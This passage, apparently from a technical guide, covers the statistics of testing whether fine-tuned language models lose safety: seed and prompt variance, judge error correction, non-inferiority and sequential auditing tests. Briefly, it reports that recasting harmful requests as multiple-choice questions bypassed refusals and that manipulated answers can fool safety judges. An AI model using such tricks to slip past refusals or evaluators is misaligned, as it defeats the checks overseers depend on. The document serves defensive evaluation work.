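The binomial calculation assumes that the model has one true rate and that the only uncertainty comes from the limited number of answers. Fraser and colleagues examined what else affects the score. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on versions of Alpaca and Dolly, a similar public collection, without safety-related questions. They cut Alpaca to the size of Dolly, 14,624 examples. Each run lasted five epochs (passes through the data), and they saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) after each epoch. They trained each model on each dataset with five seeds, which produced 100 checkpoints. Training the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions produced another 50.

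The test was SORRY-Bench, a list of 440 harmful requests, ten in each of 44 categories. The judge was a small model that other researchers had trained on 2,640 human-labelled examples to recognise whether an answer fulfils the request. The paper describes the two starting models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the versions without instruction training, so it is unclear how much refusal training the models had before fine-tuning. This uncertainty matters more for how much safety the models lost than for whether the scores are repeatable.

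When the researchers ran the benchmark five times on the same checkpoint, the scores varied, generally more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. They used a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. When a user asked for the cruellest possible remark about Asian students, one Llama checkpoint scolded the user in one run and produced a racist attack in another.

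Training again with a new seed also changed the result. The largest spread reported in the paper came from the Llama model after four epochs on Dolly, where five seeds gave fulfilment rates between 0.73 and 0.82 with the same data and settings. Some of this gap is due to chance in the sampling of answers. If each of the 440 answers were an independent draw with a 78% chance of fulfilment, five runs would typically span about 4.6 percentage points. The actual span was nine, so the seeds probably produced models with different safety. But this was the most extreme case among many, so the usual effect of a seed must be smaller. Every combination of model and data still ended up substantially more harmful than its starting point, so the seed changed only how much safety was lost.

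A higher temperature raised the average rate for the Llama models but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones. Fraser and colleagues recommend testing at all the settings users can choose. Temperature zero gives repeatable scores, but a tester who uses only that setting misses the answers a model gives occasionally.

The researchers' results and the choice of prompts together make three sources of variance. A rough formula shows how each responds to more testing:

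variance of the score ≈ σ²(seed)/S + σ²(prompt)/n + σ²(answer)/(nKS).

Here S is the number of models trained with different seeds, n is the number of prompts, and K is the number of answers each model gives to each prompt. The three σ² terms measure how much safety varies between seeds, how much the chance of a harmful answer varies between prompts, and how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary.

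A developer about to release one particular checkpoint can leave out the seed term, because users will never encounter the models that other seeds would have produced. The answer term still applies. So does the prompt term, because the 440 prompts represent all the harmful requests that users might make. Only someone who wants to reproduce the benchmark score itself can treat the prompts as fixed.

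Adding new prompts usually reduces random error more than collecting repeated answers to the same prompts. Suppose a model gives harmful answers half the time to 40 of 440 prompts and never to the other 400. Its rate of harmful answers is 4.5%, and with one answer per prompt the standard error (the typical size of the random error) is about 1.0 percentage point. Collecting five answers per prompt reduces it to 0.76 points, while collecting the same number of answers from five times as many different prompts reduces it to 0.44. Repeats are still useful for finding prompts on which the model is inconsistent, and they take less work than writing new prompts.

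The seed term matters when the test is meant to judge a training recipe, as when a company retrains an adapter every week and wants to approve the procedure once, or a researcher claims that a fine-tuning method preserves safety. In Fraser and colleagues' extreme case, the standard deviation between seeds works out to roughly three points. Testing a single model on more prompts would neither reveal nor reduce this variation, so the tester has to train several models. The researchers accept that this is expensive, and ask reviewers to weigh five runs of one model against single runs of five models. A company with a limited budget can avoid the problem by testing every checkpoint before release instead of approving the recipe. If it trains five models and keeps the safest, it should test that one again on fresh prompts, because part of its lead over the others will be due to luck.

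Training on the model's own answers did far less damage than training on human-written ones, and after one epoch on its own answers to the Dolly questions the model was slightly safer than before. Fraser and colleagues conclude that new content in the data causes most of the harm, rather than the mechanics of LoRA training. A new dataset therefore needs a new test, even when the rest of the recipe has already passed.

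### Benchmarks and judges that disagree

Averaging over more prompts does not help if the prompts or the judge don't measure what the developer cares about. Vishnubhotla and colleagues took their 1,840 prompts from SORRY-Bench (440), XSTest (200) and two parts of BeaverTails (700 and 500). GPT-4o selected the last 500 as clearly harmful. When the researchers checked its labels on 100 prompts, they agreed with 78, so even whether a prompt is harmful is partly a matter of opinion.

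The mathematics-trained Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on the 500 selected BeaverTails prompts. A developer who had only one of these lists would have wrongly predicted the result on the other. A pooled score would depend on how many prompts each list contributes. It is better to report each list separately and to decide before testing which of them can block a release.

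The choice of judge can also reverse a result. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Llama Guard 3, which labels content as safe or unsafe, with the SORRY-Bench judge, which labels whether the model complied. In models trained on Alpaca, compliance was generally more common than harm, because a model can give a safe answer without refusing. The two measures agreed more closely for larger models. For Llama-3.2-1B, harm sometimes fell between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose.

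This may partly explain why the two Canadian studies conflict. Fraser and colleagues found that harmfulness rose or stayed level during training, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally fell in the first two epochs and then recovered. The earlier study used only the compliance judge, and the later one relied mainly on Llama Guard. The choice of judge probably doesn't explain the whole conflict, because the studies also used different data and the later one's learning rate was ten times as high.

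Neither judge measures how much damage an answer could do. Fraser and colleagues give the example of a request for insults to use against a relative at dinner. One model wrote a harmless remark about the economy and another wrote a string of obscenities. The SORRY-Bench judge labelled both as fulfilling the request. Google's Perspective API, which estimates the probability that a reader would find a text toxic, scored the remark 0.04 and the obscenities 0.90.

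Incoherent answers cause more obvious scoring errors. One case was the single letters that ARC-trained models gave in reply to harmful requests. In another, a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on true-or-false questions replied "FALSE" when a user asked how to destroy the evidence of a murder, and Llama Guard labelled the reply unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured coherence by perplexity, which is high when another language model (here GPT-2) assigns a text a low probability. They found that the measured harm rate rose with perplexity among the Qwen3-4B checkpoints, which they attribute to the judge scoring a lack of ability as a lack of safety. This error also makes repair methods such as Safe LoRA look better at restoring safety than they are, because Safe LoRA restored some coherence on these tasks as well as lowering the harm rate.

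Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting perplexity beside every safety score. That would flag the ARC models for a closer look, but it would not show whether they are safe. A model that answers only in letters can still do harm if the user lists several ways to commit a crime and asks which is best. The researchers therefore also suggest rewriting the harmful prompts in the format of the fine-tuning task, and cite work in which turning harmful requests into multiple-choice questions bypassed refusals.

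### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

If a tester knows how often a judge is wrong, simple algebra can remove the error from the average. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out such a correction for language models that act as judges, and epidemiologists use the same one to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the share of harmful answers that it labels harmful, and c its specificity, the share of safe answers that it labels safe. If the true harmful-response rate is h, the judge will report on average

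m = s·h + (1 − c)(1 − h),

where the first term counts the harmful answers it catches and the second counts its false accusations. Solving for h gives

h = (m + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

With a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 97% and a measured rate of 8%, the corrected rate is (0.08 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.87, or 5.7%. Specificity matters more than sensitivity here because most answers are safe. When the true rate is 5%, a one-point drop in specificity raises the measured rate by 0.95 points, while a one-point drop in sensitivity lowers it by only 0.05 points.

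The tester has to estimate s and c by having people label some of the answers, so both estimates are uncertain. Suppose people label 200 answers as safe and the judge wrongly flagged six of them. The estimated specificity is 97%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 93.6% to 98.6%. A measured rate of 8% could then correspond to a true rate anywhere from 1.9% to 7.5%, and the limited number of test prompts adds further uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends confidence intervals that include both kinds of uncertainty. A single figure for agreement with people, such as the SORRY-Bench judge's 81%, is not enough for the correction because it does not separate harmful answers the judge missed from safe answers it wrongly flagged.

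The correction fails if fine-tuning changes the judge's error rates, and there is good reason to expect that it will. Fine-tuning often changes a model's style, and *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that a change in style alone could raise the share of harmful answers that a safety judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also found that judges tested on one model's answers do worse on another's. The invented cases below show what happens if a tester measures the judge's error rates on the incumbent and applies them to the candidate. They use the largest fall in sensitivity reported in *Know Thy Judge*.

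| Case | True rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Measured rate | "Corrected" rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 5% | 90% | 97% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| Candidate with harmful answers in an unfamiliar style | 8% | 66% | 97% | 8.0% | 5.8% |
| Candidate with odd but safe answers | 5% | 90% | 90% | 14.0% | 12.6% |

With a margin of two points, the second row is a false pass, because a real worsening of three points looks like less than one. The third row is a false alarm, because the update made nothing worse. More prompts would only make the tester more confident in the wrong figures. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against using the same error rates for different models without a justification, and recommends reporting how much the judge's quality differs between the two models. It also warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining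 bias can make the worse one look better. Most routine updates are probably close to that situation.

The remedy is to have people label a sample of the candidate's own answers. In a test with 440 prompts and a measured rate of 8%, the judge flags about 35 answers, and one person can read all of them in an afternoon. That removes the false positives without any formula. Harmful answers that the judge missed are harder to find because they are among the other 405. If a reader checks 100 of those and finds no harm, up to about 3% of the 405 could still be harmful, which is large compared with a true rate of 5%.

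Someone who wants a harmful model to pass could exploit the judge's failure to catch some harmful answers. Eiras and colleagues found that some judges labeled every harmful answer as safe when the answers were deliberately manipulated, and an attacker might be able to train a model to write that way. An automated service that reaches a verdict in 13 minutes leaves little time for people to read the answers, so it depends on its judge working as well on a customer's model as on the models used to validate the judge.

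## A paired test that the update is no worse than the model it replaces

After testing the incumbent and the candidate on the same harmful prompts, a developer has to decide whether to release the candidate. Two rules sound alike but behave very differently: release the candidate unless the data show that it is too harmful, or release it only if the data show that it is not.

Statisticians call the second rule a non-inferiority test. It comes from drug regulation, where the US guidance is the Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016). The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) describes a version for side effects, in which a company has to show that a new treatment does not increase the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount. For a fine-tuning update, the corresponding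 risk is harmful answers.

### How each rule responds to noise

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that stands until the data contradict it. The null hypothesis is that the candidate is within the margin under the first rule, and that it is worse by more than the margin under non-inferiority. A test limits how often the tester wrongly rejects the null hypothesis, usually to 5%, so the first rule limits false alarms and non-inferiority limits false passes.

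Let d be the measured worsening (the candidate's harmful-response rate minus the incumbent's), s its standard error and m the margin. The developer releases the candidate if

no harm detected: d − 1.645s ≤ m

non-inferiority: d + 1.645s ≤ m.

The formulas differ only in one sign. Noisier data make s larger, which makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder.

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) illustrates this with a candidate that is truly 20 points worse, a margin of 5 points and a standard error of 10. The middle row of this table shows that example, and the other rows use the same normal model.

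| Standard error | 20 points worse, released if no harm detected | 20 points worse, released under non-inferiority | Unchanged model, released under non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 9% | under 0.001% | 26% |
| 10 points | 56% | 0.08% | 13% |
| 20 points | 81% | 0.8% | 8% |

The first rule rewards a developer who wants to release an update for testing less, whereas non-inferiority gives them a reason to test more, because even an update that changed nothing will usually fail a small non-inferiority test.

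OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) uses the first rule to compare that model with its predecessor on difficult conversations in eight categories. It describes the two as comparable, meaning not significantly different, in every category except gore and sexual content. Hate was therefore rated comparable, although the share of acceptable answers fell from 90.4% to 82.7%. The fall in sexual content was smaller, from 85.7% to 80.6%, but significant, so the hate test probably used fewer conversations.

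For extremism the share fell from 100% to 94.3%. OpenAI doesn't state the number of conversations next to these scores, but we can work out a maximum. The predecessor had no failures, so every change was for the worse, and six such changes would have been significant at the usual 5% level. There were therefore at most five, which at a failure rate of 5.7% means at most 88 conversations, if each got one label. Five new failures in 88 are compatible with a true worsening of up to about 12 percentage points. OpenAI chose these conversations to be hard and also monitors its models after launch, so the release may well have been reasonable. But "comparable" is a poor description of a category where the test could not rule out a loss that large.

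### Counting the prompts on which the models differ

When two models answer the same n prompts, some answers are safe from both and some are harmful from both. These cancel out of the comparison. Let b be the number of prompts on which only the candidate complies, and c the number on which only the incumbent does. Then

d = (b − c)/n and s = √[((b + c)/n − d²)/n].

Pairing the answers usually makes s much smaller. If the incumbent's harmful-response rate is 5%, the candidate's is 6.2% and they differ on 2.4% of prompts, the variance is between four and five times smaller than with a separate set of prompts for each model. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, estimate a similar, fivefold reduction for ordinary accuracy tests.

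McNemar's test (1947) uses only b and c. If the update changed nothing overall, each prompt on which the models differ is equally likely to count for or against the candidate. The exact version calculates how often fair coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

Suppose that on 500 harmful prompts the candidate newly complies with 9 and newly refuses 3. The table also shows the results for 2,000 prompts with the same proportions.

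| | 500 prompts | 2,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Newly complies / newly refuses | 9 / 3 | 36 / 12 |
| Measured worsening | 1.2 points | 1.2 points |
| McNemar's exact test, two-sided | p = 0.15 | p = 0.0007 |
| One-sided 95% upper bound on the worsening | 2.3 points | 1.8 points |
| Release if there is no significant harm? | Yes | No |
| Release under non-inferiority with a 2-point margin? | No | Yes |

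With 500 prompts, McNemar's test finds no significant harm, but the true worsening could still exceed the 2-point margin. With 2,000 prompts, the worsening is statistically significant but small enough for the developer to accept. These two findings are compatible because McNemar's test looks for any difference, while the non-inferiority test checks whether the worsening is smaller than the margin. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) likewise reports a statistically significant effect (p = 0.017) that was within 2 points when models were tested inside ReAct, a program that has a model alternate between reasoning and using tools. All these verdicts assume that the judge's labels are correct, and a judge that errs more on one model than on the other could reverse them.

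The bounds of 2.3 and 1.8 points come from a normal approximation, which assumes that the random error in d follows a bell curve. That is roughly true when many answers change, but it is not a finite-sample guarantee. If both models give identical results on 50 prompts, for example, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an upper bound of zero, even though a true worsening of nearly 6 points could have gone undetected.

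A model's scores can also change between runs of the same test. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B again on the same accuracy benchmarks, in some cases with different hardware or software, and 1.3% to 2.8% of the scores changed even at temperature zero, because of rounding errors in the arithmetic. The 12 changed answers in the example, 2.4% of 500, are within that range. Such changes go in both directions about equally, so they add noise rather than bias. Running the incumbent a second time takes little compute and shows how much noise to expect.

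The most complete use of such a test on harmful prompts evaluated a change in how models run, not a fine-tune. Some models send each token through a few of many small subnetworks, called experts, and operators can make them faster by using fewer experts. In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) found that this weakened refusals in some models, and proposed using all the experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of each answer. They then tested whether their repaired versions of three models were non-inferior to the originals within a margin of 3 points, using 889 requests combined with an instruction not to refuse. Two models passed, measuring 0.6 and 0.8 points worse than the originals. The third measured 2.6 points worse and failed because the upper bound on its worsening was above 3 points.

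That failure is not evidence of harm beyond the margin. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues reran unmodified models on a different set of 472 prompts, the rate shifted by up to 2.75 points, almost the whole 3-point margin. They also report choosing that margin after running the first two models, though they fixed the analysis of the 889 requests before generating any answers to them.

### Why more categories need no correction

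A developer usually wants the update to be acceptable for malware, fraud, self-harm and every other category on the list, each with its own margin. Running many tests normally increases the chance that one of them goes wrong, and the standard remedy is to make each test stricter. A release decision that requires a pass in every category doesn't need this. The argument takes four steps:

1. Suppose the candidate is truly too harmful in at least one category, for example malware.
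2. To release it, the developer must get a pass in every category, including malware.
3. The malware test passes such a candidate at most 5% of the time, because that is how the tester set it.
4. Passing all the tests cannot be more likely than passing that one, so the chance of a false pass is at most 5%.

The argument works for any number of categories, whether or not their results are related. It covers only the decision, so a developer who wants to publish a bound for each category and be 95% sure that all of them hold still needs to correct for multiple comparisons.

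Zhang, Wu and Qian checked this in simulations with 512 prompts per category, a margin of 2 points and 20,000 trials per setting. The harmful candidate was 2.2 points worse in one category and 8 points better in the others. The safe one was 1 point better in every category.

| Categories | Harmful, released if no harm detected | Harmful, released under non-inferiority | Safe, released under non-inferiority | Safe, same test with 2,048 prompts |
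|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.7% | 2.9% | 96.0% | 100% |
| 8 | 98.9% | 2.6% | 69.4% | 100% |
| 32 | 99.7% | 2.6% | 23.9% | 100% |

The first rule gets worse with more categories because it includes the standard correction for multiple comparisons. To avoid false alarms across 32 categories, the tester requires much stronger evidence of harm in each one, and so misses the single bad category.

The 99.7% figure is less alarming because the harmful candidate was only 0.2 points over the margin, an excess too small for 512 prompts to detect reliably. By a normal approximation, the same rule would release a candidate 6 points worse in one category only about 5% of the time. But the first rule has no limit on how often it releases harmful candidates that holds for any size of harm and any amount of data.

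As with fixed pass marks, adding categories made false alarms more likely, so fewer safe candidates passed. The developer can collect more prompts or merge categories that don't need separate protection, rather than lower the standard.

### Why more candidates do

Fine-tuning often produces many possible updates, such as checkpoints from different epochs, adapters trained with different seeds, or mixtures of the old and new weights. If the developer tests them all on the same prompts and releases any that passes, the argument about categories is reversed, because one lucky result among many is enough for a false pass. With 100 candidates that are all too harmful, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

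In the simulation by Zhang, Wu and Qian, a developer who tested 100 candidates with no correction released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials. Each candidate was 2.05 points worse, just over the margin, and the candidates' random errors were independent. Real checkpoints from one training run are similar and tend to have similar errors, so testing many of them would probably inflate the error rate less, but a developer cannot know how much less.

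The developer can handle the search in three valid ways. The first is to divide the 5% risk among the candidates, so that each of 100 has to pass at 0.05%. The chances of a false pass then add up to no more than 5%, and in the simulation the rate fell to 3.0%. The second is to fix an order in advance, test the candidates in that order at the full 5%, and stop at the first failure. A harmful candidate can then be released only if the first harmful one in the list passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. The third and simplest is to search freely on one set of prompts, choose a single candidate, and test it once on another set.

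Retraining after a failure and testing again on the same prompts is also a way of searching through candidates, one at a time. This may be worse than testing a fixed list of candidates, because the developer has seen which prompts the model failed and can train the next one to pass them. Zhang, Wu and Qian therefore treat a repaired model as a new attempt that needs new data. Checking the results as answers come in and stopping when they look good also raises the false-pass rate, unless the test accounts for it.

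### When no candidate passes

If the test fails, the developer keeps the incumbent. Zhang, Wu and Qian make this fallback part of the procedure. The incumbent cannot be worse than itself, so it needs no test, and the whole procedure has at most a 5% chance of releasing a model that is worse than the incumbent by more than an allowed margin. The developer has to save the incumbent's exact weights and, if answers vary between runs, its recorded answers.

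Keeping the old model isn't always possible or wise. A customer can't keep using it if the provider is about to retire the base model. And if someone has just discovered a serious fault in the old model, being no worse than it is too low a standard.

All of the paper's real-data runs ended in the fallback. The researchers trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, treating each of the ten digits as a category and setting a margin of 3 points. In five runs they continued training on only the digits 0 to 4, which cut average accuracy from 94.8% to 73.0%. In five more they continued on all ten digits, which raised it to 95.9%. They then tested one mixture of old and new weights from each run. All ten mixtures failed, including the five from runs that had raised average accuracy.

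None of the candidates could have passed. With 35 to 37 test images per digit, the allowance for random error was about 41 points, so a candidate would have had to beat the incumbent by about 38 points on every digit. That was impossible because the incumbent was already right more than 90% of the time. A short calculation before the test would have shown this. The researchers report these failures and have not yet applied the procedure to a language model.

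### How many prompts a pass takes

For their guarantee, Zhang, Wu and Qian used Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on how far an average can stray from its true value. It holds for any number of prompts, as long as they are independent draws from the kind of request the test is about. It leads to a sample size for each category of

n ≥ (W²/2γ²) · (√ln(1/α) + √ln(K/β))².

γ is the distance between the candidate's true worsening and the margin, α is the accepted risk of a false pass, and β is the accepted risk of blocking a candidate that is that far inside the margin. K is the number of categories. W is the width of the range of possible results for one prompt. It equals 2 because the difference between two safe-or-harmful labels runs from −1 to +1.

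If the margin is 2 points and the update changes nothing, γ = 0.02. With a 5% risk of a false pass, an 80% chance of correctly passing the update, and one category, the formula gives 5,000 × (1.731 + 1.269)², or about 45,000 prompts. With 13 categories, it gives about 71,000 prompts per category. Halving γ multiplies these numbers by four. For comparison, SORRY-Bench has 440 prompts in total.

These numbers are so large because Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the results. It has to allow for two models that disagree on every prompt, even though a fine-tune and its parent may disagree on only a few percent. A method that uses the observed disagreements needs far fewer prompts. The next table applies three methods to the earlier example, in which the candidate newly complies with 1.8% of prompts and newly refuses 0.6%.

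| Method | Upper bound, 500 prompts | Upper bound, 2,000 prompts | Prompts needed for a bound of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 2.3 points | 1.8 points | about 1,000 |
| Exact binomial limits | 3.3 points | 2.2 points | about 3,000 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 12.1 points | 6.7 points | about 94,000 |

The second method takes an exact 97.5% upper limit for the rate of new compliance and subtracts an exact 97.5% lower limit for the rate of new refusals. Each limit is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, so the difference is an upper limit on the net increase in compliance that holds at least 95% of the time. This method needs roughly a thirtieth as many prompts as Hoeffding's. The update that passed with 2,000 prompts fails under this method, with an upper limit of 2.2 points against a margin of 2, so its earlier pass depended on the approximation. The developer should name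 the method before running the test and, when a result is this close, collect more prompts before trusting it.

The normal approximation gives a sample size of n ≈ 6.2v/γ², where v is the share of prompts on which the models disagree, γ is the margin, and 6.2 comes from the same 5% significance level and 80% power. For a 2-point margin, the test needs about 370 prompts if an unchanged model disagrees with the incumbent on 2.4% of them, and about 1,550 at 10% disagreement. The figure of 370 is optimistic because only about nine answers would change, too few for the normal approximation to be accurate. Kübler and colleagues say that nobody can give a general sample size for detecting a loss of a given size, because v is unknown until both models have answered.

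They also suggest leaving out questions that are unlikely to change. On a large accuracy benchmark, they ran the original model ten times with some randomness and found that nearly half of the questions never changed their score. After they dropped these, the benchmark still had most of the questions that later distinguished the original from compressed versions. This seems dangerous for refusals, because the prompts that never change are mostly those that the incumbent always refuses, and if a fine-tune breaks refusals, the damage will appear on those prompts.

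All these calculations assume that the prompts are independent. Ten rewordings of one request provide less evidence than ten separate requests, because a model that accepts one wording will probably accept the others. If the 2,000 prompts in the example were 200 requests in ten wordings each, with a correlation of 0.5 between results for different wordings of the same request, they would be equivalent to about 364 independent prompts. The upper bound would then rise from 1.8 to 2.5 points. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets out a method for grouped data of this kind that includes a non-inferiority test for two models.

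### Who chooses the margin

In drug regulation, the company proposes a margin and must justify it to the regulator. The European Medicines Agency says the company should base a safety margin on how much added risk is acceptable, and set it before the trial. If a trial of feasible size cannot rule out a difference that matters, the company should admit this instead of choosing a margin that the trial can meet. The company also should not widen the margin because it expects benefits elsewhere. By the same logic, a candidate model's better coding score would not justify a looser safety limit.

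Recent studies of language models have chosen the margin in both ways. *Safety Under Scaffolding* uses 2 points because its researchers think that is the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy, and it also reports results for 1, 3 and 5. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which compares LoRA with full fine-tuning for training detectors of unsafe prompts, also uses 2 points, but because that is about two standard errors on its test set. Basing the margin on the standard error is defensible when comparing training methods, but in a release test it would let a developer allow more harm by using fewer prompts.

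A margin is easier to judge as a number of answers. If a service receives 5,000 requests a day like those on the test list, a 2-point margin allows up to 100 more harmful answers a day. Someone has to decide whether that is acceptable, and the decision will differ between insults and instructions for a weapon. If the incumbent's harmful-response rate is 0.5%, a 2-point rise is also a fivefold increase, so a developer could require the candidate to meet both an absolute limit and a relative one. Using two tests needs no correction for multiple comparisons because the candidate has to pass both.

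For an unchanged model, passing with a margin of half a point takes 16 times as many prompts as passing with a margin of 2 points. For the most serious categories, a developer may never have enough prompts to use a small margin. It is more honest to say so and have people read every answer than to report a pass at a margin too large to defend.

The developer sets the margin and also wants to release the model, so an outsider should at least be able to see the margin, its justification and the date it was set. The outsider should also check that the prompts are hard enough to reveal a difference between the two models. The European Medicines Agency warns that a badly run trial makes two treatments look more alike than they are, which makes a false finding of non-inferiority more likely. Prompts so crude that any model refuses them have the same effect. Some drug trials guard against this by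 giving a third group of patients a placebo. A developer could similarly test a copy of the incumbent with deliberately weakened refusals, which takes only a few harmful training examples to make. If that copy also passes, the test gives very little evidence that the real candidate is no worse than the incumbent.

### Losing a little with every update

A margin that is reasonable for one update may be too wide for a series of ten. If each candidate is truly 1 point worse than the model before it, every one is within a 2-point margin, but the tenth is 10 points worse than the original. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated it for diagnostic software. Each new version was slightly worse at either finding disease or clearing healthy patients, alternating between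 the two, and improved by half as much at the other. Testing each version only against the last approved one let both measures decline substantially.

Testing only against the original version also has a fault: it lets the developer lose every improvement made since. Feng and colleagues instead required each version to be acceptable compared with all earlier approved versions, which kept the decline under control. Because a new version has to pass every comparison, the developer doesn't need to correct for the number of comparisons, for the same reason as with categories. However, in a simulation where versions alternately got better and worse, testing only against the latest version gave the best average performance.

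The risk of a false pass also accumulates, since ten releases tested at 5% each can carry a total risk of up to 50%. Zhang, Wu and Qian suggest dividing a total risk among the planned releases in advance. A company that retrains an adapter every week and wants to keep its risk for the year below 5% would then have to test each update at about 0.1%.

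## A test that watches for change as answers arrive

A test with a fixed number of prompts wastes effort on a badly damaged model, because a hundred answers may be enough to justify blocking it. It can also end too early on a model that is close to the margin. In a sequential test, the tester checks the results after every batch and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a sequential test that detects changes in a model's behaviour and needs only the models' outputs. A company could run it on each new fine-tune, and a regulator with ordinary customer access could check that a provider is still serving the model the regulator certified.

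### Betting against the null hypothesis

The test works like a betting game. The tester starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis. Each batch of answers multiplies the wealth by a betting score, which is above 1 if the bets did well and below 1 if they did badly. A bet is allowed only if it would not increase the wealth on average when the null hypothesis is true. The tester rejects the null hypothesis if the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted risk of a false alarm. For a 5% risk, this threshold is 20.

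In this invented example, the null hypothesis is that an update changed nothing overall, so when only one of the two models complies with a prompt, it is equally likely to be either one. The tester bets half of the current wealth that the candidate is more harmful. If only the candidate complies with a prompt, the wealth is multiplied by 1.5, and if only the incumbent complies, it is multiplied by 0.5. All other prompts leave it unchanged. The bet is fair under the null hypothesis because the average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1.

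| Batch of 100 prompts | Newly complies | Newly refuses | Betting score | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3.38 | 3.80 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 5.06 | 14.4 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 32.4 |

The tester rejects the null hypothesis after the fifth batch. If the wealth had still been below 20, the tester could have run any number of further batches without raising the risk of a false alarm above 5%.

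This guarantee is called Ville's inequality. Suppose the null hypothesis is true and the tester stops as soon as the wealth reaches 20. Let P be the chance that it ever does. Those runs end with at least 20 and the others with at least zero, so the average final wealth is at least 20P. But the average final wealth in such a game cannot exceed 1, so P is at most 1/20, regardless of the number of batches. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, describe the result as an extension of Markov's inequality, which gives the same limit for a single look at the data. They call a wealth that obeys these rules an e-process.

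Being able to stop at any time makes the test somewhat less sensitive. A wealth of 32.4 corresponds to a p-value of 1/32.4, or 3%, while McNemar's exact test, used once on the same 12 new compliances and 2 new refusals, would give a one-sided p-value of 0.6%. The true risk of a false alarm is also usually below the stated 5%, because the wealth tends to jump past 20 instead of landing on it, and because real tests end after a limited number of prompts. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) analyses this gap to find lower thresholds for tests of limited length.

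### Comparing whole distributions of scores

Richter and colleagues do not limit their test to safe-or-harmful labels. They use a behaviour score, a number from 0 to 1 that a scoring program gives to each answer, for instance for toxicity. Over many prompts each model produces a distribution of scores, and the null hypothesis is that the two distributions are no further apart than a tolerance ε. The distance between them is

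D = max over φ of (average of φ(b) − average of φ(b′)),

where b is the incumbent's score on a prompt and b′ the candidate's. The function φ can be any function that a small neural network is able to compute, as long as its values stay between −q and q for some q below ½. If no such function has a different average for the two models, the distance is zero. This comparison can detect changes that an average would hide, such as a model that has become milder on most prompts and much more toxic on a few.

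When the judge gives only two labels, the best φ takes the value q for one label and −q for the other, so the distance simplifies to D = 2q·|p − p′|, where p and p′ are the two harmful-response rates. The tolerance is then 2q times a margin on the difference between those rates, except that the absolute value counts an improvement the same as a worsening.

The test runs as follows:

1. The tester chooses α and ε, sets the wealth W to 1 and starts with an untrained network φ.
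2. Both models answer the next batch of prompts, and the scoring program scores the answers.
3. For each prompt the tester multiplies W by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε, using the network as it stood before this batch.
4. If W has reached 1/α, the tester stops and reports a change.
5. Otherwise the tester trains the network on all the scores so far, so that it would have won as much as possible on them, and returns to step 2.

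The network must set its bets before it sees the batch, because it could win by fitting noise if it trained on the answers first. The factor for each prompt is divided by e^ε. When the distance is within the tolerance, the average factor after this division is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never above 1, so the network can't expect to make money. It makes money in the long run only if it finds a difference large enough to offset the division.

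### What the toxicity experiments found

Richter and colleagues first tested for any change at all, with ε = 0. They removed the safety training from Llama3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-1.1-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct using LoRA adapters of rank 16, trained on 50,000 instructions with unsafe answers, which gave ten damaged checkpoints for each model. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of text openings, and Google's Perspective API scored the toxicity of the continuations. Each test used up to 2,000 prompts in batches of 100, and the researchers repeated it 48 times per checkpoint.

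For the Llama checkpoints closest to the original, the test detected the change in almost 80% of runs. It detected changes in more distant checkpoints more often and with fewer prompts, sometimes a few hundred. Results for the other two model families were similar. Random noise added to the toxicity scores slowed detection, but the detection rate eventually reached the same level.

To measure false alarms, the researchers compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. The rate stayed below 5% for all three models over 24 runs of up to 4,000 prompts. The same check on the ten damaged Llama checkpoints found no false alarms for nine and a rate of 8% for the other. The proof is the reason to trust the 5% limit, since these runs are too few to confirm it. One alarm in 24 runs is a rate of 4.2%, and a model with no alarms in 24 runs could still have a true rate of about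 12%.

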